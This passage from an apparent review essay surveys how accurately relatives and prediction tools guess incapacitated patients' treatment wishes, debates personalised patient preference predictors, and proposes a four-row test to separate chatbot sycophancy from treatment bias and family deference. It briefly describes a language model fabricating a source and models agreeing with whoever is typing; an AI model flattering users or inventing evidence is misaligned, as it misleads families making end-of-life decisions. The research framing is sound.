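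For dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median of 71% across studies, with a range from 33% to 100%. A few studies suggest that physicians are worse than relatives at guessing what the patient would want, so a doctor's guess is a poor replacement.

These percentages include agreement by chance. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patient-surrogate pairs about treatment for an acute stroke. In one scenario, patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted 192 of the 200 choices correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always answered "yes" would have done better. The kappa for that scenario was only 0.18, and it was no higher in the other three.

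In the 16 studies, surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing preferences beforehand made no difference. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) adds that such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know, which would leave them more confident but no more accurate. However, one of the dementia studies, with 50 pairs, found that earlier discussion was associated with substantially higher accuracy.

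Relatives may also consider more than what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. Some of their errors may have come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept.

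McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020) claim in *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* that surrogates who contradict a patient's wishes usually do so by continuing treatment. They call this well known but give no figures. If they are right, a model that faithfully followed surrogates would recommend too much treatment even if it had no bias toward treatment itself. However, many families in the German neurology consultations wanted less treatment than the doctors did.

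### Predicting the patient's wishes without the family

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as well as their relatives do. Surveys suggested that most Americans consider a permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate no better than death. In one, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Many also want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1% chance of an acceptable result. The rule therefore predicts that a patient wants treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of keeping the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise.

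In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Surrogates did better here than in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many gave no percentages, so the researchers had to apply the rule by judging whether the description sounded hopeful.

Relatives and the rule can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Suppose 100 patients are in a permanent coma and 75 of them would have refused treatment. The rule predicts refusal for everyone, so it is right about those 75 and wrong about the other 25. Relatives might be right about 60 of the 75 and 15 of the 25, also 75 in total. They would then say that 30 patients wanted treatment and be right about half of them, though only a quarter of all the patients wanted it. So a relative's report is useful evidence about a patient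 with unusual wishes, while a rule based on the average person is always wrong about that patient.

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. Their Patient Preference Predictor would use large surveys to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first version built with machine learning, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, one on facts a hospital record would probably contain, and one on more detailed information about the person's preferences.

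*AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, from the Technical University of Munich, reports that a program predicted participants' wishes about treatment after a cardiac arrest as well as their relatives did, or better. Its average accuracy reached 70.6%. As with the stroke scenario, that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many participants wanted treatment. The program used conventional prediction models, so the result doesn't show what a chatbot would do.

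In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their personalised predictor, which would learn from the patient's own writing, against its published critics. Some of the exchanges affect how far to trust such a tool over the patient's family.

One objection is that the model could fall back on the views most common in its original training data, even after further training on the patient's text. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that they want experiments to settle, because developers can control how strongly the new text changes the model. Those experiments would need to report results separately for people with unusual preferences, because a predictor could be very accurate on average and still fail the 25 coma patients in the example.

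Critics also doubt that social media posts show what a person values, because people present a polished version of themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that people do the same when they plan their care with a doctor or relative present, and that interviews, questionnaires and health records could replace posts. On privacy, they would ideally have people consent to the use of their data while they still can, and note that a model can run on a hospital's own computers.

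The hardest question is how accurate a predictor has to be. The original proposal required only that it be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues object that a tool for challenging a surrogate should clearly outperform surrogates. Arithmetic supports their objection. Suppose the daughter and the predictor are each right 70% of the time on a yes/no question, both answers are equally common, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time (0.49 / 0.58). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the prediction gives the hospital no reason to overrule her. In practice, the daughter and the predictor would often rely on the same facts and make the same errors, so their agreement would add less than this.

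Earp and colleagues concede that the strongest case for the tool depends on a large gain in accuracy. They argue that a predictor no more accurate than relatives could still ease the relatives' burden and could help patients who have no surrogate. The second argument is better, because decisions for those patients would otherwise be made with no evidence of their preferences.

Marchegiani disputes part of the evidence. Supporters cite a study in which language models predicted people's attitudes from interviews with about 85% accuracy. She points out that those models were given the interview transcript when they answered. Training a model further on years of messages is a different method, and she expects it to do worse. It also discards the date of each message, its recipient, and whether it was a joke.

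She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's messages and documents and show the family the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they favor or oppose a treatment. The family and doctors would then decide how much weight to give them. Earp and colleagues' own example supports her case. They imagine a predictor that explains its answer by citing a 1990 e-mail in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. The retriever would show the family that e-mail, whereas a language model might cite one that doesn't exist.

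Predicting a patient's wishes could do more good while the patient can still correct the prediction. McElfresh and colleagues imagine a program that uses its predictions only to choose questions. It might ask a man whose lung cancer may return whether his wishes would change if he had a month to live. Doctors would later see only the patient's answers. Other commentators suggest that a personalised predictor could draft an advance directive for its owner to edit.

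Relatives have mixed feelings about tools that predict a patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had acted as surrogates supported the idea. But many wanted to decide how the hospital used the predictor, even if the patient would have preferred otherwise, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A model that treats every relative's request as a report of the patient's wishes would be wrong about people like these five.

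### Agreeing with whoever is typing

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a common explanation for sycophancy is that people may rate agreement highly. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, the audit of 60 dilemmas, names sycophancy as a risk in medical ethics but couldn't measure it because its prompts included no user's opinion to agree with. VALUEPRISM didn't include a relative asking for advice either.

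A direct test would keep the medical facts and the patient's record the same and change who is asking. The table uses the earlier case of the man with kidney failure and shows whether four imaginary models would recommend dialysis. In the rows where the doctor is asking, the doctor wants to follow the record.

| Wish in the record | Daughter's wish | Who is typing | Follows the patient | Prefers treatment | Follows the family | Agrees with the user |
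|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dialysis | Dialysis | Daughter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No dialysis | Dialysis | Doctor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dialysis | No dialysis | Daughter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dialysis | No dialysis | Doctor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first row, the three models that ignore the patient all give the same answer. Researchers therefore can't distinguish a lean toward treatment, deference to family and sycophancy by studying only daughters who demand treatment, but they can by comparing all four rows. They would need many cases, since real models will have these habits only to some degree. They should also score the recommendation separately from the tone, because a good adviser would speak more gently to the daughter than to the doctor while giving both the same advice.

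Someone using a chatbot at home may not know what the patient's record contains, or may leave it out, a difficulty this test removes on purpose. The daughter might write that her father was always a fighter and ask whether dialysis is right for him. Even a model with no tendency to agree with users could support her, because nothing she wrote counts against dialysis. Before recommending anything, the model should ask her whether he ever talked about dialysis and whether his doctor might have recorded what he said.
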